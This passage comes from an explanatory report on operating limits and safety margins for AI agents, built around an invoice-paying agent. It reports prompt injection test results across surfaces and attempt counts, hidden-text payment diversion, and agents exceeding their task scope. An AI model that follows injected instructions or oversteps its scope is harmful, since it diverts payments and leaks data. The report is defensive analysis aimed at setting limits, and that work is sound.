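Prompt injection results are harder to turn into a limit because they depend on how many times the attacker can try. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material. The security company Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and counted an attacker as successful in a scenario if any of 15 attempts worked. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's method is more realistic for an invoice agent that reads emails, because a fraudster can easily send 15 invoices.

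The tests on dots were even closer to the invoice agent's situation. OpenAI sent each of 100 simulated dots 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks meant to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. By the same arithmetic used for capacitors, 100 runs without a successful attack give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such runs would contain one. Human testers did find weaknesses, but OpenAI writes that their attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either "highly permissive prompts" or advanced techniques spread over several channels. OpenAI says it considers deployment appropriate for this reason.

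An engineer might read that as a description of where the system fails, and publish a limit against giving open-ended permission to an agent that reads strangers' email. OpenAI instead tightened the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. Users don't have to remember a limit that is built into the product. But a user who writes permissive prompts will not learn from the product that testers had more success under those conditions.

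### Documents that do limit use

Limits that a user can act on are easier to find in the documentation for narrower services. For Textract, which reads scanned documents such as invoices, Amazon gives a minimum text height of 15 pixels. That corresponds to 8-point type scanned at 150 dots per inch, which a clerk could check with a ruler. Amazon does not state in the documentation how accurate Textract is just above 15 pixels or how quickly accuracy falls below that height, so the limit might include a generous margin or none.

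Since 2022 Amazon has also published AI service cards, which describe the intended uses and limitations of its services and advise customers to test them on their own material. Microsoft's equivalent, the transparency note, tends to state limits in words. The note for its Azure OpenAI service advised customers to avoid uses in which an error could seriously injure someone. It also advised against relying on the models where current and accurate facts are crucial, unless people review the output or the system answers from the customer's own documents. The second piece of advice has the structure of an envelope, because the permitted tasks depend on what the system reads and whether a person checks the result. But it contains no numbers, so customers could reasonably disagree about whether a use complies.

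For agents, companies have combined advice with restrictions in the software. When Anthropic began a trial of Claude as an agent in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported that prompt injections had succeeded in 23.6% of its tests before it added new defences and in 11.2% afterwards. In the same announcement, it advised users to keep the agent away from sites with financial, legal or medical information, and it blocked financial services sites altogether. Anthropic did not explain how these restrictions on inputs related to the test results. They seem to be based on the harm a successful attack could do, since the figures give no indication that attacks succeed more often on bank websites than on other sites.

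OpenAI similarly turned off internet access by default in the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in 2025. It advised users who turned access on to allow only the sites they needed. This resembles the invoice company's choice between the internal ledger and the open web, and Codex starts at the least demanding setting.

Some advice is drawn directly from test results, but it concerns cost and quality more than safety. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for software developers, recommends one of five "effort" levels for each kind of work. Effort controls how much the model thinks, and so how long it takes to finish and how much it costs to run. The guide recommends medium effort for everyday office work and high effort for long unattended runs, and warns that at lower levels the model is more likely to stop before finishing a job. It bases part of this advice on internal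 tests, which showed that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability.

The guide's advice on margins is the opposite of a derating standard's. It tells developers to move down to medium effort "wherever your evals show that quality holds". Developers who follow this advice end up at the lowest setting that passed, which is the tested limit itself. That is sensible when a mistake means a mediocre summary, but an engineer choosing a capacitor for a satellite would want to leave a margin. The guide does match careful engineering practice in one respect, by telling developers to repeat their tests when they change models, because the same effort level can involve a different amount of thinking.

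### How common such statements are

The companies above document their systems better than most developers do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had some safety-specific content, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest.

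The figure of 376 makes safety reporting look better than it is, because the researchers identified safety content largely by looking for keywords. They complain that many safety sections consist of broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure, no observed failures and no account of the conditions in which safety gets worse. A deployer would need to know those conditions to find a tested limit. In a separate review of 100 Hugging Face cards, roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, but few described the model's limitations in depth.

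Chae and colleagues propose a new safety card that would record which other models shaped a model's behaviour and how it performed in safety tests that others can repeat. They would pair it with standard use policies and licences that make those policies binding. Deployers would have better evidence, but the evidence and the restrictions would still be in separate parts of the scheme, and a developer could write the policy without consulting the tests.

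The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies rather than individual models. Its 100 indicators of openness cover topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, probably in part because the indicators were revised and became more demanding. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. A company could score high and still have no operating limits, because it can be very open about how it built a model without telling anyone what to avoid.

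*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is more relevant to operating limits because it covers finished products. Its researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, using only public sources and corrections from the companies, without testing the agents. More than half of the safety entries were blank, compared with 17% of all entries. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than of the model inside it. All four were among the 13 agents at the frontier of autonomy, and the other nine had no such evaluation.

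A blank entry means that the researchers could not find any tests, though the company may have some. The companies had four weeks to correct the record, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Unpublished tests are little more useful than none to a deployer choosing an agent. Tests of the model alone also do not cover the agent's tools and permissions, which allow an invoice agent to pay the wrong person.

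### Whether published scores could bear a limit

Even where scores exist, a deployer needs to know how they were produced. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results into one database, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording or the setting that controls how random the answers are. Where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same kind of result, the outside organisations had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

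For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. A different prompt or a larger token allowance can change a score, so these differences are not necessarily due to carelessness. But part of any margin has to cover measurement error, just as nuclear engineers leave a gap for an inaccurate pressure sensor. If reputable testers get noticeably different scores for the same model, a deployer relying on one of those scores needs a wider margin than the developer's own figures suggest. The deployer usually has no second result to help estimate how much wider it should be.

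Evaluation Cards flag such problems for the reader. Each result comes with four signals about the quality of the evidence: whether others could repeat the result, how complete its documentation is, who reported it and whether it is comparable with other results. The reader still has to decide whether a score of 92% is good enough for paying invoices, which depends on how much the company can afford to lose.

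### Limits that companies have drawn from tests

In a few cases, a company has based a limit on a test result. The clearest involves Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, which gives each possible match a similarity score and by default reports those above 80%. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 99%, citing its own test, in which it searched for members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces at that threshold and got no false matches.

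Amazon's recommended 99% setting for Rekognition is a numerical limit for a stated use. It is backed by a published test, and the limit is stricter where mistakes do more harm. It still has no margin, because Amazon recommended the same setting it tested. A limit was also unusually easy to set for Rekognition, because it does one thing and users can trade missed matches against false ones by changing a single number, which they can't do with an invoice agent.

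When developers of general-purpose models have set limits based on tests, they have mostly done so to prevent misuse. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI changed how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that the models had become easier to trick into giving harmful help. Anthropic, using the engineers' term, chose a "wider safety margin" for the filters that block dangerous requests because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The company accepted that the filters would also stop some harmless work. It does not give the size of the margin.

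Developers may have addressed misuse first because they control the filter and will probably be blamed if it fails. In ordinary use, the point at which a system fails depends partly on the deployer's data and permissions, which the developer cannot test. But this does not explain why OpenAI stated no such limit for the dots, since it had the agent, the test and two failure rates. It could have written something like, "Dots exceeded their scope in 8.6% of runs of seven tasks and 19.7% of runs of twelve, so give them no more than four related tasks before starting afresh." None of the cards, notes and guides described above contains such a sentence about a general-purpose agent.

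## What forms of operating envelope have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have proposed several forms of operating envelope for AI, and most are more exact than anything in a system card. An envelope can be a set of conditions, a list of permitted actions or a claim about safety. People can write down its boundary from experience, compute it from records, or find it by testing the system until it fails. Few proposals specify how far inside that boundary the published limit should lie.

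### Safety reserves inside the model

An early attempt to bring engineers' margins into machine learning put the margin in the model's training instead of its conditions of use. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, starts from the two kinds of reserve that engineers keep between strength and load, the safety factor (a ratio) and the safety margin (a difference). A learned model carries no load, so Varshney uses its risk, which is the average cost of its errors. Developers normally train a model to make this average small on the data they have, but they may not know what data it will meet in use. Varshney writes θ for whatever is unknown, and proposes choosing the model h that minimises one of these two quantities:

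max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)  or  max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Here R(h, θ) is the risk of model h if θ is true, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that could be built by someone who knew θ. For each candidate model, the developer calculates how far its risk exceeds R*(θ) under every possible θ, then picks the model whose largest excess is smallest.

Suppose a company does not know whether next year's invoices will be mainly domestic or mainly foreign. Model A would misread 2% of them in a domestic year and 12% in a foreign one, while model B would misread 3% and 5%. The best possible model for each kind of year would misread 2% and 4%. At worst, model A makes three times as many errors as the best possible model and model B makes 1.5 times as many, so Varshney's rule selects B. A company that put the chance of a domestic year at 90% and compared only average error rates would have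 chosen A, which averages 3.0% against B's 3.2%.

Varshney recommends such rules for uses like medical diagnosis and lending, where mistakes do real harm and a model may make only a few predictions. A streaming service choosing how much to compress its video can rely on the average. The rule protects only against possibilities that the developer thought to include in θ. It produces a sturdier model, but users still don't know when to avoid using it, so a clerk with model B can't tell which invoices to keep away from it.

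### Conditions that people write down

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to be used. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which Heidy Khlaaf wrote for the security company Trail of Bits in 2023, extends the ODD to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every task it might do. Khlaaf recommends that assessors define each application first and assess it separately, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

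Khlaaf replaces the roads and weather of a driving ODD with five categories:

- the application, such as finance or health;
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race and age;
- the assets at stake, such as money and data.

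Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training images underrepresent some groups. Assessors rate this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency, add safeguards, and rate it again.

This procedure makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but it does not determine where the limit should be. Khlaaf points out that engineers can measure how often hardware parts fail at random, whereas software failures come from the design and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Khlaaf leaves estimating the likelihood of software failures to later research. An assessor could therefore write "domestic invoices only" for the invoice agent without being able to show that this is the right limit.

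### Boundaries computed from data or found by stress testing

At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, compute an ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point with numerical coordinates, such as speed and altitude. Around each point they place a kernel, a smooth bump whose height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. They then combine the heights of all N bumps at a new point x into a single score, the affinity:

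α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × [1 − α₂(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

If two bumps each have a height of 0.5 at x and the rest are near zero, the affinity is 0.75. Conditions count as inside the ODD when their affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers hold back some records and set the threshold so that it would wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%. If they also have records of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, they shrink the bumps that raise the affinity there until it is low enough.

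They tested the method on data for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is still in development and is expected to include AI. The data contained 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Because they knew the true ODD, they could check the results on a million new points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the ODD. With the 10% setting, however, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because much of the permitted space was missing from the recorded flights.

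The method handles gaps in the data well. The researchers removed a region from the vertical data and compared their kernel boundary with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every point. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the removed region, while the kernel boundary accepted 4%, and 0.6% after the researchers marked the region as off limits. This kind of boundary can therefore represent limits that depend on one another, like the voltage and current limits of a logic chip.

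Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense and does not establish that operation there is safe. If the invoice agent had paid 300 fraudulent bills without anyone noticing, bills of that kind would be well inside its computed envelope. The method also works on numerical quantities, so it handles the length of an invoice better than the difference between answering a query and changing bank details.

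Stress testers instead set limits by looking for failures. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* is the company's own account of a service it sells, published on a British government website. Its testers give a system inputs that a person would expect to cause trouble, such as foggy or rotated images, and inputs with small changes that nobody would expect to matter. They then define the operational limits as the points beyond which the system is likely to fail. To test the invoice agent, they might tilt a scanned invoice one degree at a time until the agent misread the total.

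Of the methods described so far, this is the closest to how engineers test parts. But Advai reports no measurements and names no client, so its account is evidence of what the procedure involves, not of how well it works. The company concedes that the tests cannot cover every scenario and need repeating, and that the client needs its own experts to decide how much failure is acceptable.

### Envelopes as safety claims

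Once someone has found a boundary, they need a way to state what it guarantees. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses safety cases for this, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The researchers, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims into types.

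A "constrained" claim is that a system is safe under stated conditions, for example when it receives only text, the text comes from internal sources, and the users are authorised employees. Under an "envelope-constrained" claim, the system is safe while it stays within an envelope that tests have validated, and it must stop, reduce what it does or hand over to a person when it detects that it has left.

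Lee and colleagues separate both from claims about what a system is unable to do. "The invoice agent is safe when it reads only the ledger" is a constrained claim, and it may be true even if the agent can also browse the web. Tests of the agent's work on ledger entries would be evidence for it. "The invoice agent cannot reach the web" is a claim about a technical block, and the evidence for it would be tests of that block.

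The reaction in an envelope-constrained claim depends on noticing that something is out of bounds. Ordinary software can detect a breach of a "text only" rule by recognising an image file, but a breach of a performance limit is much harder to detect, since an agent that has begun to misread invoices may give no sign of it. At most 10% of the reviewed studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. The evidence can also go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing, because another company often owns the underlying model and may update it without notice. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to list the changes that would require new tests.

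### A formal envelope for the invoice agent

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope specifically for agents that work inside companies. They write it as a list of five components:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

The table applies their definition to the invoice agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π (pi) | Actions the agent may take | Match an invoice to an order; draft a payment; answer a supplier's query |
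| Σ (sigma) | Subjects it may reason about | Supplier invoices and orders |
| Φ (phi) | Safety properties that must always hold | Read only the ledger and known suppliers' emails; send money only to the account on file |
| Γ (gamma) | Regulations that bind its decisions | Tax and sanctions rules on payments |
| Λ (lambda) | Autonomy level, from L0 to L3 | L0: a person approves every action |

At L0 the agent only makes suggestions. At L1 it proposes a plan for a person to approve, at L2 it acts within set bounds and asks when it is unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards.

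An agent's run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and every rule in Φ and Γ holds. Suppose the agent reads a known supplier's invoice, matches it correctly, and drafts a payment to an account number hidden in white text. The action and subject are both allowed, but the account is not the one on file, which breaks a rule, so the whole run fails.

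The compliance test leaves out Λ. An agent rated L0 that sent a supplier a permitted answer without waiting for approval would pass, unless the company had also written the approval requirement into Φ or Γ. The definition also has no separate component for input sources, so the rule about emails had to go under Φ. A company using this definition should probably write its approval requirements and its limits on input sources as explicit rules.

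Tuan and Sanyal also propose a certificate based on simulated scenarios. An agent that passes at least 95% of them is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs human review, and one below 80% is rejected. They require more scenarios and a higher pass mark at higher autonomy levels, but leave engineers to set the numbers for each level. An overall pass rate doesn't show which scenarios an agent failed, so an agent could be approved even if it failed every scenario involving a fraudulent change of bank details.

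Tuan and Sanyal's pilot tested ways of generating scenarios, not whether certified agents are safe. They produced 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and checked them against 125 legal requirements. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined users. Both figures are well short of the 95% coverage they want for a certificate, so an envelope can be precisely defined while most of its rules remain untested. The structured method did no better at detecting 25 faults they had planted in agents.

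Operating conditions are harder to list when a system faces opponents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and asked whether a driving-style ODD would work for military agents. They note that people can specify weather, road types and speeds fairly well in advance, but not what an enemy will do. An agent may also gain tools after its tests, or remember things that change its behaviour from week to week. They conclude that testers can still support narrow claims about one role in one context, but not broad claims about the whole system. An invoice agent also faces opponents, because fraudsters will adapt to whatever it accepts.

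### Requiring more certainty for riskier actions

The autonomy level in Tuan and Sanyal's envelope applies to the agent as a whole. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) instead defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of individual actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An action belongs to this set if it is what the user asked for, it rests on admissible evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to take it.

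In one example, an agent rebooking a business trip can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It asks about a fare increase close to that cap, and it has to refer an international trip to someone else.

An agent often has to infer from emails and documents whether the conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. An action a is inside the envelope if:

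Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises. The company might require 90% for drafting a payment, 99% for making one and 99.99% for changing a supplier's bank details. Suppose the agent assigns a 99% probability to each of the four conditions. If they are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so the agent could draft the payment but not make it.

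Some permitted actions are unsafe in combination. Armesto and Kolb mention a user who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. An envelope for the invoice agent would need rules about sequences of actions as well as single actions.

The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb present no tests of it. Its main weakness is the source of the probability: if the agent supplies its own estimate, a convincing forgery will raise that estimate when it should fall. The formula also measures only whether an action is authorised, not whether it is correct. An agent with full authority to pay an invoice could still pay the wrong amount.

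### Which proposals include a margin

| Proposal | What fixes the boundary | Margin below the tested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Varshney | Worst case among listed uncertainties | None on use; the reserve is in the model |
| *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* | Assessors' judgement | None |
| Christensen and colleagues | Density of past records | None measured from failure |
| Advai | Failures under stress | None stated |
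| Lee and colleagues | Conditions that the evidence validated | None |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Share of scenarios passed | None |
| Armesto and Kolb | Probability that the action is authorised | A higher bar for riskier actions, not derived from tests |

The proposals that base the boundary on tests put it at the tested limit. Christensen and colleagues' boundary is cautious where records are sparse, but that caution depends on where the system happens to have operated, and nobody chose it to offset a known error. Armesto and Kolb come closest to setting a margin, because they demand extra certainty where a mistake would be more serious.

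Deployers could add margins to most of these schemes without changing their structure. A company could test its agent to the standard for L2 and publish L1. If tests supported a fare cap of 200, it could publish a cap of 150. With the kernel method, it could warn users at a higher affinity than the boundary value. Christensen and colleagues suggest graded warning zones like this.

AI developers already use margins for another purpose, to act before a model becomes dangerously capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks. The company also sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, the company assesses how close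 the danger is and prepares a response. If models are improving too fast for the "safety buffer" to remain adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, describes the buffer as a way to cover the gap between rounds of evaluation. The 2026 version does not specify the buffer's size. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model, and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that a model would not pass a dangerous level between tests.

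In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both.

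A developer can use these buffers to decide when to add safeguards, but an accounts clerk could not use them to decide which invoices to give an agent. Deployers could still apply the same reasoning to rated limits. Suppose a company retests its agent every three months, and the length of the longest invoice that the agent reads reliably has varied by up to five pages between tests. A rated limit at least five pages below the latest result would allow for another change of that size before the next test.

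### Does the declared domain match the learned one?

A margin helps only if the envelope limits something that affects whether the system fails. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) doubt that envelopes usually do this. People describe a driving domain in terms of roads, markings and weather, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may divide them quite differently. They give the example of an image-recognition system that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of where she was heading.

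They argue that a more detailed description of the domain will at best close a few gaps, and may create false confidence. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, aren't necessarily the ones that make a given network fail. Similarly, a company could restrict its agent to short domestic invoices when the agent's errors depend on the typeface. Halving the permitted length would then appear to add a safety margin without protecting against those errors.

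Tuan and Sanyal saw a similar failure when they tried out an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents. The fault was in the configuration, not in a learned model, but few people writing an envelope would have thought to list accents.

Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find its actual domain, then designing safeguards and monitors around the gaps, though they say they are unsure how feasible this is. Deriving the domain from data is only a partial answer because people still choose which quantities to record. If they leave out typeface, for example, a kernel method cannot set limits on it. Stress tests are more promising because testers can try changes that no person would think important, but the tests reveal only the weaknesses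 that those changes happen to trigger.

Another approach is to let the model hand cases it is unsure about to a person. Varshney discusses this "reject option" and warns that a model's confidence is unreliable where the model had few or no training examples. Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

The best reply may be to limit what the system can do as well as what it reads. If the invoice agent can only draft payments, a clerk has a chance to catch a wrong account number, whether the cause was an accent, a typeface or something nobody has thought of. This depends on the clerk checking carefully, but nobody has to know in advance which invoices will confuse the agent.

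## How could limits on input sources and autonomy be set?

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to give it instructions. A deployer can therefore rank the agent's input sources by who can write to them, and use prompt injection tests to decide how far down the ranking the agent may read. Autonomy is harder to rate because the result depends on the agent's supervisors as well as the agent. The two limits also affect each other, since an agent that has read a stranger's text can do much less harm if it cannot make payments.

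### Who can write to each source

Ranked this way, the invoice agent's sources run from the ledger through known suppliers' emails to the open web. But text from one source can end up in another. Clerks copy descriptions from suppliers' invoices into the ledger, so outsiders have written some of it. An email from a known supplier may come from a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The FBI counts this as business email compromise, a type of fraud to which victims reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024. And if the agent follows a link in an email, it is reading the open web. It makes sense to rank each source by the least trusted person whose words can end up in it, which would put the ledger's free-text fields level with suppliers' emails.

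Test results give some support for treating outside material as the main danger. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks directly from a user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material. OpenAI used different attacks in the two tests, so outside material isn't necessarily 75 times as dangerous. The percentages also measure how often attacks succeeded in a test environment, not how likely a real company is to suffer a breach.

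### Prompt injection rates by surface

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has results for different "surfaces", the kinds of environment in which an agent works. For each surface, Anthropic gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
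|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are filters that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter also checked the agent's outgoing actions.

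The attackers did not try equally hard in every test in the table, so the results do not establish that coding is the most dangerous surface or that browsing is safe. Gray Swan trained its coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it then tested, an advantage that real attackers seldom have. The browser testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Other tests ranked the surfaces differently. When Gray Swan used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks on Fable 5.1, with 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a computer by screen and mouse, 0.3% of coding cases and none where the agent used other software tools. VentureBeat found a similar order in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Coding attacks never succeeded in 200 attempts, while attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the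 time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If a company had rated coding agents for reading text from strangers based on the February figures, it would have had to withdraw that rating in September, when a better attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

Anthropic traced most of the September coding failures to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters detects that a request might involve cyberattacks. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A limit based on tests of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have been wrong for the product that customers use, because Opus 4.8 answers some of their requests.

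Results also change when testers improve their tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that 2.0% of Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. By then, Gray Swan had added scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and Anthropic had begun including requests that an older model answered. A deployer who had set a limit using the first figure would have needed a safety margin of at least a factor of 2.4 to allow for the second.

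The choice of model matters at least as much as these changes. On the same September test, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. An input limit that is reasonable for one model could be too risky for another, so a published limit should specify the model it applies to.

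### From one attempt to many

A fraudster who fails once can send another invoice. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
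| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

While the chance that at least one attack succeeds is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent that resists 99.9% of attacks will probably have followed at least one after a thousand attempts.

Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's prompt injection success rate as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

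The formula overestimates the attacker's success because scenarios are not all equally vulnerable. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 10% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, for which the formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts. But the attacker will succeed in almost all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 50% overall. Using the average rate therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt. It can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

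A company that runs one invoice agent doesn't know whether its set-up is in the vulnerable half. If it is, an average over all scenarios understates the company's risk. The share of scenarios breached is more informative than the share of attempts that succeed, but testing the company's own configuration would be better than either.

An input limit reduces n in the formula by letting fewer strangers write to the agent. The company can do little about p, which depends mainly on the model and its filters. Suppose p is 0.5%, and the agent would encounter ten hostile messages a year if it read only known suppliers' emails, but a hundred if it also read the web. The chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% in the first case and 39% in the second. To bring the 39% down to 1% while still letting the agent read the web, the company would need a model on which only one attack in 10,000 succeeded,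 and a test with a few thousand attempts would be too small to confirm that rate.

The weak point in this calculation is n. Developers publish p for their tests, but a deployer has to estimate n, the number of hostile messages its own agent will encounter. The deployer could count the messages its filters flag, though this would omit the attacks they miss.

### Two limits that assume an attack will succeed

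Some designers avoid estimating p and n by assuming that an attack will eventually work. In October 2025, Meta published a rule of this kind, the *Agents Rule of Two*, which concerns three properties of an agent:

- it processes input that people outside the organisation could have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

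An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session without supervision. If a job needs all three, a person must approve what the agent does, or the deployer must have another reliable way of checking it. The deployer can also start a new session so that the untrusted text is no longer in the agent's context.

The invoice agent has all three properties if it reads suppliers' emails, consults the ledger and makes payments. Somebody would have to type in every invoice if the agent couldn't read the emails, and it couldn't match invoices to orders without the ledger. The company loses least by removing the agent's power to pay and having it draft payments for a clerk to make. Payments are then slower, particularly outside office hours, and the company still has to employ the clerk.

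Meta's rule is easy to check, and it remains valid as attackers improve. But it is coarse, because it treats an agent that can send a calendar invitation the same as one that can send a million dollars. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, objected that even two properties can be too many. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it reads hostile text and can change things. Meta also wrote that the rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes, and that a compliant design can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

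OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 as an optional setting for organisations whose staff are likely targets, such as executives and security teams. It mainly blocks the ways an attacker could get data out. In this mode ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request that might carry private data leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off features for which OpenAI could not guarantee this protection, including agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many web pages.

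Users of Lockdown Mode lose access to current information and most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent. A clerk could not use it to check whether a supplier had changed its address that morning. OpenAI said most users don't need the setting. Even in this mode, hostile text in a stored page can make an answer wrong, although no data escapes. If the answer gives a fraudster's bank account number and the clerk uses it, the payment goes to the fraudster.

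Both of these limits are independent of the measured attack rate, unlike a margin below a test result, so they are a good starting point for a company with no test data of its own. A company with good data may find them too strict for small payments and too loose for large ones.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has a scale for the other limit, based on the role left to the user.

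| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
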